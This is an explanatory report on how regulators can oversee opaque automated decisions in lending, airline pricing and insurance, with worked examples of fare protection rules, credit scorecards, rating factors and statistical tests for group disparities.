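# Regulating outcomes when no one can state the decision rule

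## What can a regulator control when nobody can state the rule?

Banks, insurers and airlines decide millions of individual cases a year, such as whether to approve a loan, what premium to quote, or what to charge for a seat on a given day. Software now makes many of these decisions or sets their terms. Such decisions follow a decision rule, which maps the facts of a case to a result. The rule exists even if nobody can write it down, which is often the case in these industries.

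Regulators have worked without a stated decision rule for decades. They forbid firms to use certain facts, such as an applicant's race. They send examiners on routine inspections without suspecting any particular breach, a practice called "supervision" in banking and insurance. They take complaints, and they carry out outcome audits, which check a system's actual or simulated decisions without relying on an account of how the system reaches them. How far these methods can go depends partly on why the rule is unstated. If a firm is keeping the rule secret, a court can order the firm to hand it over, but a court order can't help if nobody is able to write the rule down.

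### Why a rule goes unstated

Some rules are too large to restate in a form people can understand. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a lender whose credit score draws on more than 500 features of a borrower's file and is fitted to the records of over 200,000 borrowers. The score comes from boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. The lender could state the rule completely by printing every branch, but no reader could tell from the printout which kinds of applicant do badly. Blattner and colleagues therefore assume a regulator who sees only a short linear summary of the model in terms of a few key variables. The regulator cannot see what the model does outside that summary, and two models with the same summary can treat the same applicant differently.

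No single department at an airline holds the whole pricing rule. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) draws on the internal data and pricing code of a large US airline, covering 300,000 flights over two years. One department plans the network and fixes the number of seats. Another sets a menu of possible fares. A third handles revenue management, the software-driven control of how many seats go on sale at each price and when, and its analysts forecast demand. A program then combines these inputs and allots the remaining seats to the fares on the menu. Analysts who think the resulting prices are too low inflate their demand forecasts to raise them. Someone with the program's code therefore still couldn't explain why a given fare was high, because part of the reason is an analyst's adjustment to the forecast. Job advertisements collected for the study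 show the same division of labor at all major airlines and at hotel, cruise and car-rental companies.

Outside vendors spread a rule across even more organizations. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) points out that public agencies often buy decision systems under contracts with confidentiality terms. An agency with such a contract may be applying a rule it has never seen.

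Cofone and Strandburg focus mostly on organizations that could disclose a good deal but choose not to. These organizations usually argue that applicants would game the system and that competitors would copy it. New York City school officials have used both arguments to withhold details of the lottery that assigns children to schools. The gaming argument holds less often than its users suggest. It requires that applicants can easily change the facts the system measures, that the measure is loose enough to manipulate, and that the change improves their score without making them more deserving. A borrower who starts paying on time after learning that late payments count against her is not gaming the system, because she deserves the better score.

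The copying defense is stronger in commercial markets, but it also protects firms for an unusually long time, because a rival cannot buy a lender's decisions the way it can buy a machine and take it apart. Those decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants, who each see only their own.

Cofone and Strandburg are also suspicious of firms that say their models are too complex to explain. They argue that the firm chose the model, that a more explainable one often performs nearly as well, and that even the most opaque system has an objective and training data that its owner can describe. This is a fair answer to a firm that says it can disclose nothing. It is less useful to a regulator who wants to know how the model treats older applicants in practice, because someone still has to examine the decisions to find that out.

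Human decision-makers posed the same problem. Loan officers and underwriters (the insurance staff who price a risk) relied on judgment that they could only partly put into words. In remarks reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes an experiment in which about 50 specialists at an insurance company priced the same realistic cases. The experiment measured the difference between two underwriters' premiums, divided by their average. By this measure, premiums of $8,000 and $14,000 differ by 55 percent. *How noisy is your company*, from strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55 percent in an audit of underwriters at an insurer, so whatever guidelines they had did not settle the price. For claims adjusters assessing identical claims, the median was 43 percent. Senior executives in various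 industries, asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments, gave a median answer of 10 percent.

US credit law treats people and software alike. The official commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) applies it to all methods of evaluating credit, "whether performed judgmentally or by use of a credit scoring system." Software is easier for a regulator to test, because an examiner can run a file through a model, change one fact and run it again, whereas a loan officer will remember the first file.

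### Where a regulator can act

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they govern: planning, acting or output. A technology-based rule prescribes the action, such as fitting a particular filter to a factory chimney. A performance-based rule prescribes the result and leaves the means to the firm, for example by capping workers' exposure to a chemical. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces that approach at least to the Code of Hammurabi. A management-based rule requires the firm to plan. Under 1996 regulations, US meat and poultry processors must identify the hazards at each stage of production, choose points where they can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct the process when a reading exceeds the limit.

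Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right type of rule depends on how much it costs the government to measure the result and how similar the firms are. Performance rules work well when measurement is cheap. Prescribing a method works well when firms are similar and their technology is stable, since officials need to find a good method only once. The case for management rules is strongest when measurement is expensive and firms differ, because each firm knows its own hazards better than any official does.

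Automated decisions do not fit this scheme well. Lenders' models differ and change, which is a reason not to prescribe a method. Judging their output is also difficult, even though every approval and every premium is recorded. A regulator wants to know whether a refusal was justified, but a lender does not observe whether the people it refused would have repaid the loan.

For decisions about individuals, it helps to distinguish five points of control: permitted inputs, the form of the model, the firm's management process, outcomes, and redress.

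Restricting inputs requires the least understanding of the model, since an examiner can start with a list of variables. But input rules still get complicated. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes most of the rules under US credit-discrimination law, lets lenders combine a statistical score with human judgment. Under its commentary, a lender may use an applicant's age in a qualifying score but may not weigh it directly in the part of the same decision that relies on human judgment.

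That commentary also illustrates a rule about the model's form. A score qualifies only if it is "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound," and the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates an applicant "mechanically." A stricter regulator could permit only models that an examiner can read in full, such as a regression on a few variables, though people dispute whether the clarity is worth the lost accuracy.

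Rules about the management process govern who tests a model before launch, how often staff check it afterwards and what they must do when a check fails. They seem the natural response to a decision rule that several departments share, because a regulator can require one person to answer for the combined result. But they can also produce only paperwork. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less and has a state-authorized planner certify each plan, but doesn't require anyone to carry the plan out. Federal meat inspectors have more power because they can take their own samples as well as read a plant's records.

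Regulators can check outcomes by sampling a product, and the equivalent for lending or insurance is an outcome audit. These audits usually rely on a disparity test, which statistically compares decisions, prices or errors between groups of people. The test works whether the rule is secret or complex. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, large gaps between groups, or errors that fall mostly on one side, would create a presumption that the firm must explain itself and disclose more. The firm has little justification for withholding error rates, since they don't reveal trade secrets or how to game the rule.

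Redress deals with one case at a time. A US lender that turns someone down must send an adverse action notice, a statement of its reasons, and customers can complain, appeal or sue. Redress is not one of the three types of regulation. The closest thing to it in Coglianese and Lazer's account is liability for harm, which they consider sometimes inadequate by itself. An applicant can spot a wrong income figure in her own file, but she has no way of seeing that the lender refuses people like her twice as often as others.

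### The legal and statistical terms

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, that the law forbids firms to use in certain decisions. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, as well as income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer-credit rights. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of such a characteristic, as when a lender charges women more because they are women. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that burdens one group more than another and lacks sufficient justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company required diplomas and test scores that kept out more Black than white workers and that it could not connect to job performance. The Court accepted such claims in housing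 in 2015.

To prove disparate treatment, someone has to show what the decision was based on, which nobody can do when nobody can state the rule. A disparate-impact claim starts from the results instead, and the firm then has to justify the practice. The argument often moves on to whether there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that serves the firm's purpose about as well with a smaller disparity.

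In credit, the future of disparate impact is uncertain. Federal rules had recognized it since 1977 as the "effects test," relying on congressional committee reports. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) reverses that position on the ground that the Act's text contains no language about effects. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the Bureau had never taken this view in the rule's nearly 50 years, and the change took effect on July 21, 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer advocates at NCLC, connects the change to an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

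The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts theirs as the second suit against the rule. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and lenders object that it forces them toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Most of the evidence on fair-lending oversight comes from before this reversal, when federal rules still exposed lenders to claims based on results alone, and the same examinations might achieve less without that threat.

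Two statistical terms go with the legal ones. A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a protected characteristic. Where people of different races live in different neighborhoods, a zip code is a proxy for race. A lender can delete race from its data and keep the zip code, and a model with hundreds of other variables may reconstruct much of the missing information without anyone intending it. (Cofone and Strandburg use "proxy" more broadly, for any measurable stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know.)

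The base rate is how often the event a firm wants to predict occurs within a group. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and that 50 in group A and 100 in group B would default. A lender with perfect foresight would refuse exactly those 150 people. It would refuse group B at twice the rate of group A without using any protected characteristic. If the lender instead refused 75 people from each group, the rates would match. But even if it ranked everyone perfectly by risk, it would refuse 25 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 25 in group B who would default. Refusal rates alone therefore cannot show whether a lender is at fault. Base rates may also reflect past treatment, for instance if one group defaulted more often because lenders had charged it higher interest.

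### What it means for oversight to have worked

Coglianese and Lazer call a regulation effective to the extent that it advances its social goal, and they leave open whether the benefits exceed the costs. This report uses a somewhat more demanding standard. Oversight worked if it found faults and changed decisions at a known cost.

The faults that oversight finds must be real. If a disparity test flags a lender that predicts every default correctly, it has detected a difference in default rates between groups rather than a fault in the lender's decisions. Oversight must also change decisions, so that a lender approves a loan it would otherwise have refused or an insurer lowers a premium. A fine or a rewritten manual may lead to such changes, but many firms could pay the fine and rewrite the manual without changing their models. Finally, the oversight must have caused the change. Refusals may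 fall after an examination because credit has become easier to get everywhere, so comparing examined firms with similar unexamined ones gives better evidence.

A program's costs include the examiners' time and the firm's compliance work. They also include any loss of accuracy in the model, which other customers may pay for through higher prices. If nobody measured these costs, it may be unclear whether another regulator should copy the program, even if it improved decisions.

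## How do airline pricing, credit scoring and insurance rating reach their decisions?

Most of the formulas behind fares, credit scores and premiums appear in textbooks, and several are short enough to calculate by hand. When people cannot fully state how a decision was reached, they usually lack details about the formula, such as where one of its numbers came from or why a fact counts more heavily against one customer than another.

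### Airline fares

An airline sells the same economy seat in several fare classes, each with its own price and conditions. The cheapest may require booking three weeks ahead and staying over a Saturday night, which puts off most business travelers. Belobaba's lecture *Airline Revenue Management* lists American Airlines' round-trip fares between Boston and Seattle on October 1, 2001. The economy fares ran from $458 with both conditions to $2,262 with neither.

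An airline has to decide how many seats to hold back for people who will pay more but book later. In 1972 Ken Littlewood, of the British airline BOAC, gave a rule for the case of two fares. The airline should keep selling seats at the low fare as long as that fare is at least the high fare multiplied by the chance of selling the seat at the high fare. Suppose the fares are $400 and $150, and the airline forecasts high-fare demand with a mean of 50 seats and a standard deviation of 15. Taking $150 now is worthwhile if the chance of getting $400 later is no more than 150/400, or 37.5 percent. If demand is normally distributed, it has a 37.5 percent chance of exceeding 54.8 seats, so the airline holds back about 55. On a plane with 150 seats, it would sell at most 95 at the low fare.

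The airline protects more seats than it expects to need because it loses $150 if a protected seat flies empty, but $250 if it sells the seat cheaply and later turns away a $400 passenger. The number of protected seats moves one for one with forecast demand. If an analyst raises the mean forecast from 50 to 60, the airline protects about 65 seats, and ten fewer people can buy the cheap fare.

Real flights have more than two fares. In *Air travel demand and airline seat inventory management*, Belobaba (1987) surveyed airlines and found that they divided seats among fares ad hoc, relying heavily on human judgment. He proposed a calculation based on expected marginal seat revenue (EMSR), the fare in a class multiplied by the probability of selling one more seat in that class. In a test at Western Airlines, flights managed this way carried more passengers at lower average fares than flights managed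 by hand, and earned more in total.

A later version, EMSRb, pools all the higher fare classes and applies Littlewood's rule to the pool. In one of Belobaba's examples, an airline expects 10 passengers at $1,000 and 15 at $700, with standard deviations of 3 and 5, and must decide how many seats to keep from the $500 class. The pool has an expected demand of 25, an average fare of $820 and a standard deviation of about 5.8 (the square root of 3² + 5²). The airline protects each seat for which $820 times the chance of filling it from the pool exceeds $500, so it protects 23 seats.

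EMSRb is an approximation. An exact solution exists, but according to lecture slides from the University of Padua, it takes too much computation and airlines don't use it. EMSRb assumes that demand for each class is independent of demand for the others and that the cheapest class fills up first. Neither assumption is quite true. For example, a traveler who finds the cheap class closed may well buy the next one up.

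The software repeats the calculation as bookings arrive, which is why a fare can disappear overnight. In another of Belobaba's examples, a plane has 135 seats and six fare classes, and the airline at first allows 40 bookings in the cheapest class, at $140. After selling 32 of those, it raises its forecast for the $220 class from 27 passengers in total to 37, while its forecasts for the other classes stay the same. It then closes the $140 class, so the next customer has to pay at least $220 because of what other customers bought.

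Whether a connecting passenger can get a seat on one flight also depends on demand for the other flights in the trip. Many airlines compute a "bid price" for each flight, the least they will accept for a seat on it, and compare a connecting passenger's fare with the sum of the bid prices along the route. In Belobaba's example, three connecting flights have bid prices of $34, $201 and $169. The airline would refuse $379 for the whole trip, because the bid prices add up to $404, but accept $223 from someone flying only the middle leg.

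All of this is mechanical, and an engineer with the program and its inputs could reproduce any result. But reproducing a fare wouldn't explain it, as a 2024 study of a large US airline by Hortaçsu and colleagues shows. Using the airline's data and internal models, they conclude that no model of a single decision-maker fits the observed prices well, but that the prices make sense as the result of separate departments each supplying inputs to EMSRb.

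According to *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing* (Walsh, 2023), the pricing department draws up its menu of fares without using the company's demand predictions, and the menu nearly always includes a fare that is too low even by the company's own estimates. The revenue management department then produces inflated forecasts, which cut the number of underpriced tickets reaching customers by roughly 60 percent. Fares on the menu are sometimes more than $100 apart, so when the airline would like to charge $100 more, it does so only about 20 percent of the time. The program also prices each flight separately, ignoring both the airline's other departures that day and its competitors' fares.

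In an earlier version of the study, Hortaçsu and colleagues found that fixing one team's biases in isolation had little effect on the market, because the other teams had not adjusted optimally to those biases. Correcting and coordinating all the inputs would lower fares for leisure travelers and raise them significantly for business travelers, with a net loss to the economy in the markets studied. The published version also finds that consumers and the airline together would do worse if one rational decision-maker set the prices. These are simulations, but they suggest that a regulator who tries to fix an incoherent pricing process by putting one person in charge could raise some prices, because the incoherence may be holding them down.

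Suppose a passenger asks why she paid $220 instead of $140. Someone with the booking records could tell her that the $140 class closed on Tuesday because the $220 class had sold faster than forecast. A fuller explanation would require asking an analyst how much he had added to the forecast and why, and asking the pricing department why the two fares were $80 apart. Pricing rules often depend more on the experience of analysts and managers than on data about how customers respond to prices, according to *Machine Learning based Framework for Robust Price-Sensitivity Estimation* (2022). Software may take over some of this judgment. In a pilot that Delta (2025) described to three senators, an AI system recommends price changes and analysts fine-tune them.

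### Credit scores

The traditional credit score comes from a scorecard, a table that gives points for each fact in a borrower's file. Commercial scorecards are secret, but the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) includes a complete one, which the Fed built to study how scoring affects different groups. The Fed started with the credit records of 301,536 people and 312 variables that summarize a record, such as the age of the oldest account. It counted a person as "bad" if, within 18 months, any account fell 90 days behind or ended in something worse, such as repossession.

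The Fed divided people into three groups, each with its own scorecard: those with two or fewer accounts, those with more accounts and a clean record, and those with more accounts and a serious blemish. A program then cut each variable into ranges, testing every possible cut and keeping the one that best predicted who would turn bad. Each variable's effect had to run in one direction across its ranges, so a step up in account age, for instance, always counted in the borrower's favor. Finally, the program added variables one at a time until the next would have improved the scorecard's ability to separate good borrowers from bad by less than 0.75 percent. It kept 19 of the 312 variables.

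The points below come from the Federal Reserve's card for clean files. The borrower is invented.

| Fact in the file | Borrower | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time since last late payment | none recorded | 485 |
| Share of revolving credit in use | 30% | −12 |
| Longest time any payment was late | none recorded | −24 |
| Inquiries by lenders | 3 | −14 |
| Open personal-finance installment accounts | 0 | 0 |
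| Non-installment accounts more than half drawn | 0 | 0 |
| Total credit granted on open accounts | $50,000 | 47 |
| Average age of accounts | 80 months | 161 |
| Total | | 643 |

If this borrower raised her card balances until she was using 95 percent of her revolving credit, the second line would fall from −12 to −172. If that pushed one account past half its limit, she would lose another 6 points on a later line. Any borrower with a clean file who made the same change would lose the same number of points, whatever else was in the file.

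Commercial developers use larger samples and more scorecards, and add their own judgment to the automatic steps. They usually fit the points by logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of default, whereas the Fed used a simpler method to reduce computing. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), logistic regression had become the industry's standard method by the 1990s and remains so in regulated retail lending.

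The fixed points are also a scorecard's main weakness. Scorecards usually give each range of a variable a value based on how common that range is among people who defaulted compared with people who didn't. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that using 85 percent of one's available credit gets the same value in a spotless 15-year file as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. A loan officer would probably judge the two cases differently.

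Boosted trees can treat them differently. A single tree sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an applicant uses more than half of her available credit and, if she does, whether her credit file is less than four years old. Each path ends in a number. The program builds hundreds of these trees in turn, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. An applicant's score is the sum of her numbers from all the trees. A model with 500 trees of four levels each can contain up to 8,000 such numbers.

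In one sense this is still a scorecard, because the score is a sum and the lender can print every term. But most terms no longer correspond to a single fact about the applicant, because most trees test several variables. The effect of a short credit history is therefore spread over hundreds of trees and varies with the rest of the record. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) gives this as the reason it is hard to gauge how much any one variable contributes.

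A flexible model can capture patterns that a traditional scorecard misses. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated a population in which a short credit history was a bad sign for people using little of their credit and a good sign for heavy users. Among applicants for whom the length of credit history mattered appreciably, the scorecard's fixed value got the direction of the effect right only 28 percent of the time, while estimates drawn from a boosted model got it right 99 percent of the time. The researchers built this pattern into the simulation, so the result shows what a scorecard could miss but isn't evidence that real borrowers behave this way.

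The same simulation tested how stable the explanations for a boosted model's refusals are. One way to explain a refusal is to compare the applicant with people who passed and divide the difference in their scores among the facts about them. Sudjianto and Burakov did this twice for each refused applicant, first using a broad sample of people who had barely passed, then using only those in the sample whom the model handled most like the applicant. The main reason for the refusal changed for 32 percent of applicants.

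Sudjianto and Burakov describe one such applicant, chosen because the change was unusually large. He had recently fallen 90 days behind on an account and was using 53 percent of his revolving credit. The broad group also used 53 percent on average, so his missed payments explained all of his shortfall. Everyone in the more similar group had also missed payments, but they used only 27 percent of their credit, so his card balances became the main reason in that comparison. The model and his file were the same both times. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the model's scores with the true risks from their simulation and kept the comparison group fixed, the main reason stayed the same for 93 percent of applicants, so the model's accuracy was not the problem.

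### Insurance premiums

An insurer computes a premium by multiplying a base rate by a factor for each fact it uses. Suppose the base rate for a car policy is $600. The driver's neighborhood has a factor of 1.20, her low mileage 0.85 and her insurance score 1.45. Her premium is 600 × 1.20 × 0.85 × 1.45 = $887.40. The rating plan contains these numbers and the rules for combining them, so anyone who has it can check the bill.

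The factors begin as estimates of cost. Guidewire (2018), a company that makes software for insurers, describes the simplest method, which takes one fact at a time. If claims in a neighborhood cost 20 percent more per car than in the base group, the neighborhood's factor is 1.20. This method counts some costs twice when, for example, young drivers are concentrated in neighborhoods with high claim costs, so insurers commonly estimate all the factors together in a regression. *Ratemaking* (2001), a textbook from the Casualty Actuarial Society, warns against confusing the precision of a rate manual with its accuracy. The manual may give an exact premium, but its rates are still estimates of average cost, based partly on judgment.

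The insurance score in this example is the output of another model. Such scores often summarize a person's credit record, and insurers often buy them from outside vendors. The score could come from a boosted-tree model at a company the driver has never heard of. The NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015), from the association of US state insurance regulators, includes insurance scores of all types among the variables in a rating plan. The plan therefore shows that a certain band of scores carries a factor of 1.45, but it need not show how the vendor puts someone in that band. Compared with a neutral factor of 1.00, the score adds $275.40 to this driver's premium.

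The insurer can also depart from its own cost estimates. Actuaries distinguish the "indicated" factor, which the cost data support, from the "selected" factor, which the insurer puts in the plan. The two have always differed somewhat. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2014) lists marketing and legal compliance among the reasons, and adds that factors selected by judgment are generally close to the indicated ones. Traditionally, managers made such adjustments for a whole territory at a time.

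Price optimization does this with a model and in much finer detail. The insurer predicts how likely different customers are to leave if their premiums rise, and a program searches for the prices that best meet a business goal such as profit or retention. Suppose the indicated factor for the driver's score band is 1.30, but the program finds that people in this band rarely switch insurers, and the company selects 1.45. She pays $887.40 instead of $795.60. The rating plan lists only the 1.45, so it doesn't show that $91.80 of her premium comes from raising the factor above the indicated one.

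In this example the insurer adjusts factors that are already in the plan, which the NAIC paper calls ratebook optimization. An insurer can also add a new factor derived from its model of customer demand, or drop the table and compute a price for each policy. The Casualty Actuarial Society defends the ratebook form by arguing that customers with the same risk profile still pay the same premium. The Consumer Federation of America objects that price optimization can charge drivers with the same risk profile different rates. They disagree partly because "risk profile" can mean either the set of characteristics in the rating plan, as the NAIC paper defines it, or how much a driver costs the insurer in claims. Drivers who match on every characteristic in the plan get the same price from the table. But two drivers who cost the insurer the same in claims can differ on some characteristic and pay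 different premiums because one of them belongs to a group that seldom shops around.

Regulators could not easily tell how common this was. In a 2013 survey by Earnix, a vendor of optimization software, 45 percent of large insurers reported using some form of it. Yet state regulators, several of whom had issued bulletins against the practice by 2015, reported few filings that mentioned it. The NAIC paper suggests that insurers either did not disclose it clearly or used it outside the filed plan. It also acknowledges that regulators lacked the data to evaluate most insurers' modeling themselves, so even with the whole rating plan, they could not tell which of its numbers reflected risk.

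### What a complete rule leaves unexplained

The decision rule can be stated for scorecards and rating plans and, strictly speaking, for boosted trees, although those are unreadable. A company can also use its rule to answer a customer's question exactly if the question is narrow enough. For example, an insurer can tell the driver that she would pay $612 if her insurance score had a neutral factor. A lender can rerun a file with one fact changed, but an airline can do the same only if it has kept the forecasts and bookings as they stood at the time of the sale.

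A stated rule can still contain numbers that nobody can justify. On the Federal Reserve's scorecard for clean files, most borrowers have no value on either line about late payments, apparently because they have never been late. They get 485 points on one line and lose 24 on the other, for a net 461. A borrower whose worst late payment was less than 60 days overdue, and whose last one was at least 44 months ago, gets 474, which is 13 points more than someone who has always paid on time. The Fed's procedure kept the ranges on each line in a sensible order, but it didn't constrain the sum of the two lines. The published points don't show whether people who once slipped and recovered really are slightly safer, or whether the regression divided the points oddly between two overlapping variables.

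Even with an additive rule, the main reason for a bad score depends on what the borrower is compared with. Suppose a borrower with a clean file has been granted less than $3,000 of credit in total and has 20 inquiries on record. Compared with the best possible values, she loses 92 points for low credit and 77 for the inquiries, so low credit is the main reason. Compared with the average borrower on the same scorecard, she loses about 52 for low credit and 65 for the inquiries, so the inquiries are the main reason. Boosted trees have the same problem, but it is harder to see in them.

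Insurers face a similar difficulty because they multiply rating factors. If the driver asks how many dollars her neighborhood adds to her premium, the answer is $120 if the insurer applies the neighborhood factor first, to the base rate, and $174 if it applies that factor second, after the insurance score. The premium is $887.40 either way. The insurer can report that her neighborhood raises her premium by 20 percent, but any division of the bill into dollars per factor depends on the order it chooses.

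The largest gap is information about groups. A rating plan lists the factor for each score band but not how many older or poorer drivers fall into each band, so a regulator cannot identify a disparity from the plan alone. The Federal Reserve had the same problem with a scoring rule it had written itself. Although it knew every point value on its three scorecards, it had to match the credit records to Social Security files to find out how the scores affected people of different races and ages.

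## How is a disparity measured, and what does it prove?

Once an auditor knows which group each person belongs to, measuring a disparity takes only arithmetic, but interpreting the result is harder. The same decisions can pass one test and fail another, and some tests can make a lender appear to favor a group it is treating worse.

### Ratios, differences and scores

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 450 of 1,000 from group B. The adverse impact ratio divides one group's approval rate by the rate of a comparison group:

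adverse impact ratio = approval rate of B ÷ approval rate of A = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls it the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not adopt it, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out, so in lending it is only a rule of thumb. Researchers often use the difference between the two rates instead, here 15 percentage points, and by convention treat anything under 10 points as broadly acceptable.

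The difference between two groups' rates and the ratio of those rates can conflict as measures of disparity. Approval rates of 10 and 7 percent differ by 3 points, but their ratio is 0.7. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98 percent of one group and 95 percent of another, the approval ratio is 0.97, which is close to parity, but the lender refuses the second group two and a half times as often as the first.

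Many lenders score applicants first and choose a cut-off later. An auditor can compare the scores themselves with the standardized mean difference:

standardized mean difference = (average score of A − average score of B) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two groups have average scores of 680 and 650, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 80, the averages differ by 0.375 standard deviations. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) lists a measure of this type as common in housing.

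Unlike the adverse impact ratio, this number doesn't depend on the cut-off. If the scores in the example follow a normal distribution and the lender approves everyone above 600, it approves 84 percent of group A and 73 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.87. If it raises the cut-off to 700, the rates fall to 40 and 27 percent and the ratio to 0.66, so the lender fails the four-fifths rule with the same model and the same applicants. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, make the general point that most fairness measures assess a model together with a particular cut-off, which may reflect only how much risk the lender wants to take that year.

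Atif and Giudici propose comparing how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the actual outcomes in each group, without using a cut-off. On US mortgage data, they found significant differences between groups for all four types of model they tried. But the mortgage data records lenders' decisions, not repayments, so a model that predicts those decisions equally well for every group could be reproducing unfair decisions.

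### Chance and sample size

A gap between two groups may be luck. The usual check divides the difference in approval rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

z = (rate of A − rate of B) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n of A + 1/n of B)]

Here p is the approval rate for the two groups combined, 52.5 percent. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the denominator is 0.0223, so z is 0.15 ÷ 0.0223, or about 6.7. By convention a result is statistically significant if z exceeds 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time. It would produce a z of 6.7 in fewer than one in a billion samples.

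If the lender had only 40 applicants from each group and approved 24 and 18, the rates would still be 60 and 45 percent and the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be only about 1.3. Two groups with the same chance of approval would show a gap at least this wide about 18 percent of the time, so the result proves nothing against the lender.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't clear the lender, because a small sample can miss a real gap. If the true approval rates were 60 and 45 percent, a sample of 40 per group would give a significant result only about 27 percent of the time. To raise that chance, called the test's statistical power, to 80 percent, the auditor would need roughly 170 people in each group.

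In very large samples, by contrast, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants per group, approval rates of 60 and 59 percent give a z-score of 4.6, though the ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the gap important. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) therefore reads the EEOC's guidance as requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and statistical significance. The study tests many job positions separately, so it reports results with a correction for multiple testing. Without one, an auditor who runs 100 such tests at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect about five false alarms even if every employer is fair.

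Dividing a sample into finer groups quickly leaves few people in each. If an auditor divides 2,000 applicants by five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands, the average cell holds 50 people. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds such as four-fifths raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara instead proposes using a different statistical test for small samples and calculating the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size. With 40 people per group in the lending example, a gap would have to reach about 22 points to be significant. A regulator who asks for results on every subgroup might usefully ask for the smallest detectable disparity in each as well.

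### How controls hide a gap or create one

The gap between 60 and 45 percent takes no account of differences between the applicants. To allow for these, auditors usually fit a regression:

approved = a + b × (member of group B) + c × (other facts) + error

The coefficient b is the gap that remains between applicants who match on the other facts, which auditors call controls. In this linear form, b is also the marginal effect of group membership, meaning the change in the predicted chance of approval when only the group changes. Logistic regression gives b in less readable units, so the auditor has to compute the effect separately. She predicts every applicant's chance of approval twice, once as a member of B and once as a member of A, and averages the differences:

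marginal effect = average of [P(approved, if in B) − P(approved, if in A)], other facts unchanged

Without controls, both methods give −15 percentage points for the lender above, which is Lender 1 in the table. The table shows what can happen when the auditor controls for income alone.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Lender 1, high income | 525 of 700 (75%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
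| Lender 1, low income | 75 of 300 (25%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| Lender 1, everyone | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |
| Lender 2, high income | 400 of 500 (80%) | 450 of 750 (60%) |
| Lender 2, low income | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| Lender 2, everyone | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

At lender 1, controlling for income removes the whole gap, because fewer applicants from group B have high incomes. Income seems a good explanation here, but a control can also hide discrimination. Suppose the rows stood for two neighborhoods, with the same figures, and the lender marked down everyone in the second because most of its residents belonged to group B. Controlling for neighborhood would still remove the gap, which would hide the lender's redlining, or denial of credit to an area because of who lives there. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates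 of Disparate Impact* (2018) uses redlining to illustrate this danger.

At lender 2 the overall rates are equal, and a gap appears only when the auditor controls for income. The lender may be holding high-income applicants from group B to a higher standard. Or those applicants may have larger debts, which the lender considered, and the auditor created the gap by controlling for income but not debt.

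Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) observe in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that omitting variables is hard to avoid when an underwriting model draws on thousands of proprietary ones. Yet including every variable doesn't help much. If a model never receives an applicant's race, an auditor who controls for everything it does receive will find no effect of race, however badly the model misjudges one group. Regression with controls suits audits of loan officers, who may treat similar people differently, but it can reveal very little about an automated model that treats identical files identically.

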